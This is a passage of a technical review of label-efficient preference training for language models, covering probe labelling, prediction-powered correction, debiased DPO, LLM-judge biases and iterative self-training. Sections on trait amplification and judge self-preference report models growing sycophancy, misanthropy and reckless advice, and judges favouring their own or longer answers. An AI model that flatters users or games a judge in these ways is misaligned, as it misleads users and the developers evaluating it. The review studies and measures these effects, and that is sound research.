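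Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, need only 500 labels because their labeller has little to learn. When a language model processes a text, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. They run each labelled answer through the SFT model and record the activations at the last token from three layers near the middle. They then fit a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The probe scores both answers in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and ordinary preference training follows.

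The probe agreed with the human labels on 58% to 62% of the Anthropic pairs. When Galatolo and Beloucif prompted models of up to 14 billion parameters to judge the same pairs, the models agreed with the labels on 47% to 51%, no better than guessing. The activations evidently contain some information about preferences that the models' stated verdicts don't reflect.

With DPO on the Anthropic data, a policy trained on the probe's labels beat one trained directly on the same 500 labels used to train the probe for four of five models. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, an LLM judge preferred the probe-labelled policy 47% of the time and the directly trained policy 29% of the time, with the rest ties. When Galatolo and Beloucif gave the direct method more labels, it overtook the probe at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for most models. The probe would therefore make 500 labels as useful as two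 to five times as many used directly.

That range is probably too generous. According to the settings the paper lists for all its runs, DPO makes one pass over the data in batches of 64, and the learning rate rises to its full value over the first 100 steps. A pass over 500 labels takes eight steps, so the direct policy's training would have ended while the learning rate was still far below its full value. Even 5,000 labels give only 78 steps, compared with about 780 for the probe-labelled policy. Several passes over the 500 labels would have made a fairer baseline.

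Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO over DPO for noisy labels. On the Anthropic data, IPO with probe labels often did as well as IPO with 50,000 original labels, while DPO with probe labels clearly lost to DPO with the originals. But IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels in 12 of 15 comparisons across three datasets. Noise tolerance alone can't explain why random labels would give a better policy, and the IPO runs with original labels may have gone wrong. In a small human evaluation of Llama 3.2 3B with IPO, raters preferred the probe labels to random ones, whereas the LLM judge had preferred the random ones. The DPO results are easier to believe. Raters preferred the DPO policy trained on 50,000 original labels about 65% of the time and the one trained on probe labels 21%.

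The method may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from those that shaped existing models. In tests on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the activations for chosen and rejected answers were distinct in a pretrained Llama model, but much less so, or not at all, in the version that had been through preference training. A developer working for such a group would do better to fit the probe to a model that hasn't yet been trained on other people's preferences.

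### Correcting a proportion

Both methods trust the labeller once it has trained. The developer in the list example can instead use the 500 human labels to find out how far off the judge is. The judge labels the same 500 pairs and picks the list in 60% of them, where people picked it in 50%. It therefore overstates the preference for lists by about 10 points, and the developer subtracts this from its figure for the large set:

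62% − (60% − 50%) = 52%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. If the 500 pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pair, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. The remaining question is whether it is more precise than the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its variance, which in slightly different notation is

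p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n.

Here N is the number of cheap labels, p is the rate at which the judge picks the list, n is the number of human labels, d is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the judge's bias. The bias has a minus sign because the correction removes it, but disagreement that varies from pair to pair still adds error.

Suppose the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs. The first term is then 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000, or 0.000024, and the second is (0.15 − 0.01) / 500, or 0.00028. Their sum gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Using the 500 human labels alone gives a variance of 0.25/500, or 0.0005, and a standard error of 2.2 points. Matching the corrected estimate with human labels alone would take 0.25/0.000304, or about 820 labels, so the judge adds the equivalent of 320 human labels. Unlimited judge labels would remove only the first term, making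 the corrected estimate equivalent to about 890 human labels.

The second term grows as disagreement rises, and the variance reaches 0.0005 at about 25% disagreement. At that point the plain correction is no better than using the human labels alone. With more disagreement, the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

The developer can reduce this problem with a small change, multiplying every judge label by a factor λ, both in the large set and in the correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example, a λ of about 0.7 makes the 500 human labels worth roughly 970 at 15% disagreement, and a λ of about 0.5 still makes them worth 660 at 25%.

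*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the tuned version of the method reduces the number of human labels needed by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the cheap labels and the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 human labels used alone.

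### How often judges and people disagree

Developers usually report agreement rather than correlation. If people and the judge both choose each type half the time, then R² = (2a − 1)², where a is the rate of agreement between them. Based on this formula, the table shows how many human labels alone would match 500 human labels combined with unlimited cheap ones.

| Agreement | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
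|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,250 | 1,390 |
| 80% | 625 | 780 |
| 72% | 450 | 620 |
| 63% | 340 | 540 |

On ordinary chat, strong judges reach the level of agreement in the table's second row. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding of over 80% agreement on such chat, and adds that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters. Agreement is lower on more subjective tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judge comparing written arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time.

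A judge's agreement with a majority vote overstates its usefulness to a developer who collects one label per pair, because a vote averages out differences between raters. A related problem, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), is that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people.

Disagreement among people also limits how much a better judge could help. Suppose two labellers agree 63% of the time, roughly the figure for the Anthropic data, and all pairs are equally contentious. The more popular answer in each pair then gets about 75% of the votes. A judge that always picked it would still disagree with about a quarter of the individual labels, which is the break-even point of the plain correction.

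Pooling several judges doesn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with A, B or a tie as the options. The models' majority vote matched the human label 48% to 50% of the time, less often than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied the tuned correction to 5,360 comparisons in which model and human preferences were weakly correlated, and found only a marginal improvement over using human labels alone.

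### Correcting the DPO loss

The same subtraction works on a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call the result debiased DPO, or DB-DPO. Write ℓ(z) for the DPO loss on a pair with the human label z, and ℓ(ẑ) for the loss on the same pair with the judge's label ẑ. The corrected loss is

L = average of ℓ(ẑ) over the N judge-labelled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)] over the n human-labelled pairs.

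The first average is the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels. The second estimates the error in that loss from using the judge's labels instead of human ones. To compute it, the developer has the judge label the human-labelled pairs too. The weight w adjusts for the two sets of answers coming from different models, and equals 1 if the same model generated both.

In the earlier worked example, the policy's implicit rewards favoured the first answer by 0.50. The loss is 0.47 if the label says the first answer is better and 0.97 if it says the second is. The difference equals the margin, 0.50, and the same is true for any margin. For a single pair, the correction is therefore zero if the judge and the person agree, and adds or subtracts the margin if they disagree. In the case of disagreement, this pushes the policy toward the person's choice.

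In ordinary DPO, this push would weaken as the policy learns, but here it doesn't. If a large network can change the margin on one disputed pair without affecting other pairs, it can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by memorizing that pair. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming bounded rewards, and in their experiments they train for one pass over the data. Training for many passes over a few hundred human labels would be riskier.

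### When the answers come from different models

Human-labelled pairs often come from an old public dataset, while the judge labels new samples from the SFT model. The judge may err differently on the two. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the SFT model is to produce its two answers than the original source was:

w = [π_AI(y₁ | x) / π_Hum(y₁ | x)] · [π_AI(y₂ | x) / π_Hum(y₂ | x)].

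Pairs that look like the SFT model's own answers get more weight, but these ratios multiply across tokens. If every token in a 100-token answer is 5% more likely under the SFT model, the ratio for the answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000, so a single label could outweigh all the others. If the original source never wrote a certain kind of answer, reweighting can't show how the judge errs on it.

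The source's probabilities are also usually unknown. Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that learns to tell the two sets of answers apart, then limit every weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. The limits keep training stable but prevent the weights from correcting for a large difference between the sources. The weights had a correspondingly small effect on Reddit summaries, where the win rate was 74.6% with the estimated weights and 74.0% with every weight set to 1, a difference within the margin of error.

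### What DB-DPO achieved

Xia and colleagues built judges with a known bias for each of three tasks. For Reddit summaries, for example, the judge picked the longer summary whenever the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. These judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. One fifth of the training pairs had target labels, which means about 3,000 labels for the summaries. These were not human labels, however. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for people on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier did so for movie reviews. The win rates (%) were:

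| Task and evaluator | DPO on the mixture | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

DB-DPO beat the mixture in every comparison and closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to full target labelling, though its gains on dialogue were within the margin of error. On summaries, with Haiku as evaluator, DB-DPO scored 73.4% with target labels on 10% of the pairs, slightly above the mixture's 72.5% with target labels on 30%. With GPT-6 Luna as evaluator, the two scored about the same. Correcting the judge thus required up to two thirds fewer target labels than plain mixing.

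A developer would more naturally ask whether the judge was worth using at all. Answering that requires a comparison with DPO on the target-labelled fifth alone, which the results don't include. With judges that disagree on a third of pairs or more, the arithmetic for proportions suggests that those target labels alone might do as well. Training differs from estimating a proportion, since the judge-labelled pairs also expose the policy to more prompts and more of its own answers, but we can't tell how much this exposure helped without that baseline.

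The same paper introduces DIPO, which corrects an IPO-style objective and drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. At every step, DIPO uses new samples to estimate directly how often the policy's answers beat the reference model's, then subtracts the judge's estimated error. Xia and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate is as precise as possible for a fixed policy if the judge's error shrinks toward zero, but the proof doesn't cover training. On summaries, DIPO's win rate was 69.8% according to Haiku, compared with 65.6% for its uncorrected counterpart, but according to GPT-6 Luna it was slightly lower than the counterpart's. A variant with an extra term for the target labels reached 75.8% according to Haiku and 72.2% according to GPT-6 Luna. As Xia and colleagues point out, that term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, so some of the gain may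 come from the weaker penalty.

### The correction tested on image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline, though for models that generate images. Their method, DeDPO, applies essentially the same correction without the reweighting, because they choose the human-labelled pairs at random from the same pool. They used 1,250 human-labelled pairs and had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, label another 3,750. The table gives average scores from PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people like an image, for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

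| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the judge, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Mixing was hardly better than not using the judge at all, and for SD1.5 it was slightly worse. With the correction, using a quarter of the human labels worked about as well as using all of them. In a blind test, raters preferred the corrected model's images to the mixed model's in 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They preferred the model trained on all the human labels to the corrected one by the same margin, so the automatic score somewhat overstates how much of the gap the correction closed.

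Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on 83% of these pairs, comfortably above the break-even point. Agreement was this high partly because Pham and colleagues kept only the 5,000 pairs that PickScore ranked highest, which removed many ambiguous ones. Their method also beat mixing on an unfiltered sample. On a second dataset, where agreement was 93%, the correction added only 0.02 to 0.03 points to the mixture's score because there was little bias to remove.

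They also replaced the judge's labels with randomly corrupted ones. When only half the labels were right, the corrected SD1.5 model scored 21.65, better than the mixture's 21.56 but worse than the 21.76 from the human labels alone. As the variance formula predicts, a correction can remove a judge's bias and still produce a worse model than using only the human labels.

The correction helped least when the image model labelled its own pairs, raising the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. Pham and colleagues attribute this to training the labeller on the same human labels later used to measure its errors. It agrees with the labels it was trained on, so its estimated error is close to zero even if it is often wrong on other pairs. A small labeller like Afzali and colleagues' would have the same problem unless the developer kept some human labels out of its training.

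## Whether training on its own samples strengthens a model's biases

Human labels can correct a judge's errors on the policy's current answers. In iterative training, the policy then writes new answers, the judge labels those too, and any remaining errors carry into the next round. This could make biases grow from round to round, but the clearest growth so far comes from one setup, in which each round of DPO starts from the previous round's checkpoint and the labels always favour the biased trait.

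Discussions of this risk often run together four effects with different causes:

- The policy copies a fixed bias of its judge, such as a preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes first.
- The judge prefers text that resembles its own.
- The policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike.
- A trait that the policy already has gets stronger from round to round.

A single round is enough for any of these except the growing trait.

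### Copying the judge's habits

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Among answers to the same question, after adjusting for the model that wrote them, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

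Training passes this preference on to the policy. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a company's account of building its own model, reports that DPO lengthened the average answer on one benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers attribute the increase to a reward model that favoured long answers. Geng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they labelled the same answers in two ways, once with GPT-4o and once by always preferring the larger model's answer. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other policy.

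Self-labelling does not avoid the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the original preference pairs but substantially on the trained policy's own samples. This fits the DICE experiments, where self-labelled pairs had much longer chosen answers until the developers added a length penalty.

Position bias is easier to handle. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, a judge that favours the first one adds noise to the labels but doesn't bias them toward any particular kind of answer.

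### A judge's preference for its own kind of text

A judge that often picks its own answer may not be biased, because its answer may be the best. In Ansari and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first overall. Ansari and colleagues therefore take the average rank that the seven other judges give an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with differences ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the difference, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see them.

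On this measure, a poor judge can appear to favour its own answers. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers ranked about seventh of eight, so a judge that ranked at random would place them at 4.5 on average and appear to favour them by about 2.5 places. Weak judging could therefore explain the small positive figures for the two Qwen models, which the paper treats as clear cases of self-preference. Random ranking can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, which favoured its own answers by 2.22 places although they were second best overall.

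Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a similar objection to earlier studies. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was wrong or inferior, then replaced it with another model's equally poor answer and measured again. On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answer with a probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points higher than for another model's. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability was 43.5%, which was 22.9 points higher than for another model's. About half of the earlier findings lost their statistical significance under this test. Separating uncertainty from self-preference matters for training because votes cast in uncertainty are mostly random noise, whereas a real preference for one's own text is a consistent bias.

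The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 judges favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 showed no clear bias. The cause is also unsettled, with mixed evidence for the popular explanation that judges favour text that is predictable to them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), among the outputs most predictable to each judge, self-preference persisted on coding tasks but nearly disappeared on health questions.

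How much a policy picks up a judge's preferences depends on what the policy is trained on. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained two Mistral 7B students, one with help from GPT-4o and the other with help from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then used both helpers as judges to compare the students. Its score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. When the students imitated answers written by the judges, the score was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time under its own judge and 38% under the other. When the judges only labelled pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%, equivalent to about 53% and 47%.

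A judge's labels therefore seem to carry much less of its style than its text does, but still some. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased judge's labels could pass on a trait unrelated to the content of the answers, in some cases more strongly after a second round.

### Answers that become alike

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt and used sentence embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the average change in variety over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

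| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |

DPO removed almost six times as much variety from the Instruct model as from the Think model, which had little variety left after SFT on the output of just two teachers. The preference pairs came from other models, so these figures show how preference training can affect variety, but not what training on a model's own samples adds.

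A loss of variety can be harmless, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss there was in the variety of good answers.

Win rates and word counts can both miss the narrowing. On story prompts, the judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had lost 63% of their variety in meaning. The Think model's wording had meanwhile become much more varied. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) found that vocabulary shrank in every setting over nine generations of self-training, but one Qwen model used its remaining words more evenly, which raised other standard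 measures of variety.

In iterative DPO, the narrowing also affects the next round's data. If all the samples for a prompt make the same point, the judge can only choose between phrasings, so the model is left to learn mainly style.

### Seeding a trait and watching it

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when a model trains on its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, a mystical tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which here means recklessly bad advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 on 12 everyday questions. A run counted as amplification if, at the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points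 above the first seeded model's.

In the supervised experiments, each cycle fine-tuned the initial model afresh on the latest model's output. Traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. Traits sometimes grew in chat too, but the effect was fragile. The superstitious trait, for example, grew with 24 seed examples but faded with 26. Across several traits, repeating the runs that had shown growth from the same seeded model reproduced it in 43 of 170 attempts, but only 1 of 170 when the seeded model was also retrained. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

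DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used one model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, and four of the traits. After seeding it with 100 pairs, they repeated these steps:

1. Sample the chosen answers from the latest model.
2. Sample the rejected answers from the initial model.
3. Train the latest model on 40 to 160 such pairs, using a frozen copy of itself as the reference.

The superstitious and mystical traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The judge still rated most of the answers as coherent, although the sentences became very short in one mystical run. Continued DPO is therefore more worrying than supervised training, where a model with a runaway trait was usually too broken to use.

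The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model instead. The main exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

### Why restarting helped

The result fits the earlier calculation in which self-labelled margins double if each round builds on the last but only reproduce themselves if each round restarts. That calculation assumed soft labels, however, and Roe and colleagues' labels were hard. Their setup can be worked out from Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum. Write p₀ for the initial model and p_t for the model after cycle t. With chosen answers from p_{t−1} and rejected ones from p₀, exact training gives, apart from a normalizing constant,

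- log(p_t / p₀) = (1 + 1/β) · log(p_{t−1} / p₀) when training continues from the last checkpoint, and
- log(p_t / p₀) = (1/β) · log(p_{t−1} / p₀) when it restarts.

If each cycle trained to the optimum at β = 0.1, the difference from the initial model would grow 11-fold per cycle with continued training and 10-fold with restarts, so restarting should hardly matter. It mattered in practice because the cycles were short. With two pairs per batch, 160 pairs take 80 steps, so a restarted model is never more than 80 steps from the initial one, while a continued model moves further each cycle.

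This suggests that restarting protects a developer only if each round is small. SPA's rounds used up to 30,000 prompts, enough to move a model far from its starting point in one round. No one has tested whether restarts prevent trait growth at that scale.

### Labels that always favoured the trait

Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment used no judge and marked the latest model's answer as preferred in every pair, to represent users who always prefer the newest version. So if the model had become more superstitious than the original, the preferred answer was nearly always the more superstitious one. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings had already shown how strongly DPO exaggerates such differences.

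With a real judge, both answers usually come from the current policy, so the trait should grow only if the judge prefers it or something that comes with it. For example, a superstitious policy might produce two answers for the same person, one advising them to trust their golden thread and the other to write a to-do list. If the judge prefers the list, training weakens the trait.

The experiment therefore shows what continued DPO does with a one-sided preference, but not how often judges have one. People could plausibly have one for sycophancy, because they may reward agreement every time they see it, but Roe and colleagues did not test sycophancy with DPO. Self-labelling could also plausibly produce a one-sided preference, since the policy that has the trait also picks the preferred response.

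### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

The optimistic case is Fu and colleagues' proof that repeated self-labelling overcomes a poor start, with the policy's own log-probability as the reward. After T rounds with n samples each, their theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that share is at most

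(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the initial model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The theorem assumes that the policy can represent each round's exact optimum and that β is small enough. It also assumes that, in every round and for every prompt, the most likely answer has probability at least c and a log-probability at least γ higher than that of the second most likely answer.

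The assumption about c is demanding for answers of ordinary length. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, which makes 1/√c about 194. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, getting the first part of the bound below 10% would take about 15 million samples per round. The guarantee is more informative for short answers, such as the result of a sum.

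Fu and colleagues present their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The exact update shows why it isn't one. With log-probability as the reward, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. At β = 1, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them, and after three rounds they are 73%, 25% and 2%. The model has become more certain of the answer it already preferred. If that answer was the biased one, the bias has grown, and the model's answers have also lost most of their variety.

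In both the theory and Roe and colleagues' experiment, a policy's existing bias grows stronger when each round of training builds on the last, so the two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

### Reports of growth and collapse

Some studies do find growth or collapse, including in supervised training. Roe and colleagues cite *Bias Amplification* by Ze Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a political bias grew when GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political documents it had written itself. GPT-2 is much older than the models Roe and colleagues tested. Its documents were also all about politics, so the bias could appear in each one, whereas Roe and colleagues used open-ended prompts, many of them about personal dilemmas. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Roe and colleagues also cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that a length bias grew under DPO on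 a model's own samples, which is consistent with Roe and colleagues' own DPO result.

The most severe collapse occurred with an accurate judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Jianzhe Lin (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to solve programming problems, with an automatic judge marking each program right or wrong. Lin used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of samples that earn a reward. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed a milder version of the same pattern. Lin thinks the model came to rely on a few rewarded habits and lost its broader programming ability.

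The settings differ in what picks the better answer and in where each round begins:

| Setting | What picks the better answer | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Nothing, since every sample is an example | Initial model | Traits mostly level or fading |
| Same study, continued DPO | The latest model's answer always wins | Last checkpoint | Traits grow in many settings |
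| Same study, restarted DPO | The latest model's answer always wins | Initial model | Traits mostly level |
| Fu and colleagues, theory | The policy's own log-probability | Last checkpoint | Growing certainty |
| Lin, code | An automatic grader | Last checkpoint | Fast improvement, then collapse |

Lin's result is weak evidence about DPO because it comes from a different algorithm and concerns lost ability rather than a growing preference. Still, it shows that repeated training can be unsafe even with an unbiased judge.

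### What to monitor

Developers should compare each round's model with both the initial model and the previous round's model, because slow drift is easy to miss. In one version of Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment, the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier. The early models scored almost the same on the trait, but the trait still grew.

Length is the easiest sign of a strengthened bias to measure. Average answer length shows whether the policy is picking up a preference for long answers, and sentence length can show that one style is becoming dominant, as it did in the mystical runs.

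Measuring variety takes more than one metric. Recording entropy, the randomness of the model's next-token choices, adds almost no overhead. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it closely tracked the variety of word sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But in Roe and colleagues' runs, a related measure rose as the superstitious trait grew, and fell only in runs that became incoherent. Sampling 16 answers to a fixed set of prompts and measuring how far apart they are in meaning, as Karouzos and colleagues did, would detect narrowing that entropy misses.

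To use trait scores, a developer has to guess which traits training might strengthen. Roe and colleagues suggest tracking those that graders are likely to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. The questions should allow the trait to appear without prompting it, and a judge not used in training should score the answers, since the training judge may favor the trait.

The most general sign that a bias is strengthening is a fall in the training judge's agreement with fresh human labels on the policy's current answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which a weak judge credited answers for meeting points on a checklist. A stronger panel rejected 39% of the newly credited points early in training and 65% later on, so a check at the beginning would have missed most of the decline in agreement. Human labels are biased too.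 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people also tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, so it helps to check agreement separately on pairs of similar length.

### What to change

Restarting from the initial model has the most direct evidence that it limits trait growth, though that evidence comes only from small rounds on one 4-billion-parameter model. But restarting also limits useful lessons, and much of the benefit of self-labelling seems to come from amplifying what the model learned from the seed labels. A reasonable compromise is to continue for a round or two while the measurements look good and then restart, using the best judge available to label the new pairs.

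Limiting the number of rounds has broader support. DICE improved for two rounds, then lost most of the gain in the third. In Lin's experiments with ten consecutive short runs, carrying forward the best checkpoint of each run and stopping the next one earlier raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%. The 22.2% figure averages only three seeds and has a wide margin of error. The best number of rounds will vary, so the decision to stop should be based on a held-out measure.

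Replaying the original labelled pairs helped DICE, but its evaluations measured answer quality, not traits. The older pairs may also contain no examples of the trait, so a few new human labels on the policy's current answers would be more useful for this purpose.

Penalties can control the length of answers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, reinforcement learning initially used the reward model's score alone, and the policy learned to ask itself extra questions and answer them. With penalties for length and for divergence from the initial policy, answers averaged 1,220 tokens. But *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects training toward the others, so a policy penalized for length may learn to raise its score with lists or flattery instead.

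To counter self-preference, the developer can use a judge from a different model family. Another model from the policy's own family is a poor substitute. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If that average gives equal weight to the judge's own answers and those of the other model in its family, the published figures imply a lead of about 1.4 places for the judge's own answers and 1.2 for the other model's. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models that judge images and text.

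Using a judge less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers appears to reduce leakage. When Li and colleagues replaced each judge with a close relative of that model, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, and with an older generation from the same company it fell to 2.8%. They also tried to reduce the bias of a related judge. Changing its instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not help, but calibrating its scores on a held-out set cut its excess errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Neither calibration nor a less related judge removes a bias that judges from every family share, such as the preference for long answers, so the developer still needs human labels to measure the remaining bias.

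## Testing the result and dividing the human labels

To find out whether generated data saved any human labels, a developer has to compare the method with plain DPO trained on more labels, because monitoring the policy for drift doesn't measure this. The label efficiency of a method is the number of human labels plain DPO would need to reach the same quality, as judged by people. If a method uses 1,000 labels and plain DPO needs 4,000 to match it, the method's label efficiency is 4,000, four times the number of labels it used.

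### Reading a saving off a curve

To measure label efficiency, a developer trains plain DPO on different numbers of labels, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. People compare each policy's answers with those of one fixed opponent, and the developer plots the win rates against the number of labels. The curve reaches the new method's win rate at the number of labels plain DPO would need to match it.

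*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) applies the same idea to statistical estimates from annotated text. It compares how many human labels two methods need to reach the same error, gives both methods the same sampled labels, and includes a baseline that uses only human labels. Each judgment counts as one label, so five people labelling the same 100 sentences produce 500 labels, and a majority vote of three labellers counts as three.

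The estimated saving in human labels depends heavily on how good the plain DPO runs are. With about 500 labels, Kim and colleagues' self-labelling method, SPA, had a length-controlled win rate of 10.4%. Their DPO runs scored 9.0% with 2,000 labels and 11.4% with 6,000. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale suggests that DPO would need about 3,700 labels to match SPA, roughly seven times as many. With 1,000 labels, SPA scored 12.4%, higher than Zephyr's 11.8% with all 60,000. That saving appears to be more than sixtyfold, mostly because the DPO curve is nearly flat after 6,000 labels. Zheng and colleagues' DPO runs on a similar Mistral-based model were stronger, scoring 12.9% with a fifth of the labels and 17.3% with all of them. On their curve, 12.4% corresponds to about 10,000 labels, so the same SPA result is a tenfold saving.

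An undertrained baseline also inflates the saving, which was a problem in some of the earlier comparisons. Kim and colleagues trained their baseline for about 190 steps on its 2,000 labels, and the three rounds of SPA added about 1,800 steps. A developer should therefore tune the number of training passes for every point on the curve.

Scores on some benchmarks barely change with more labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, increasing the labels from 611 to 6,113 raised plain DPO's score only from 17.0% to 18.0%, while their semi-supervised method, SSPO, reached 26.7% with 611. If each tenfold increase in labels added one point, plain DPO would need about three trillion labels to match SSPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers did almost as well as SSPO, so this test mostly measures the style of the answers and can't measure a saving in labels.

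### Savings in GPT-4 labels

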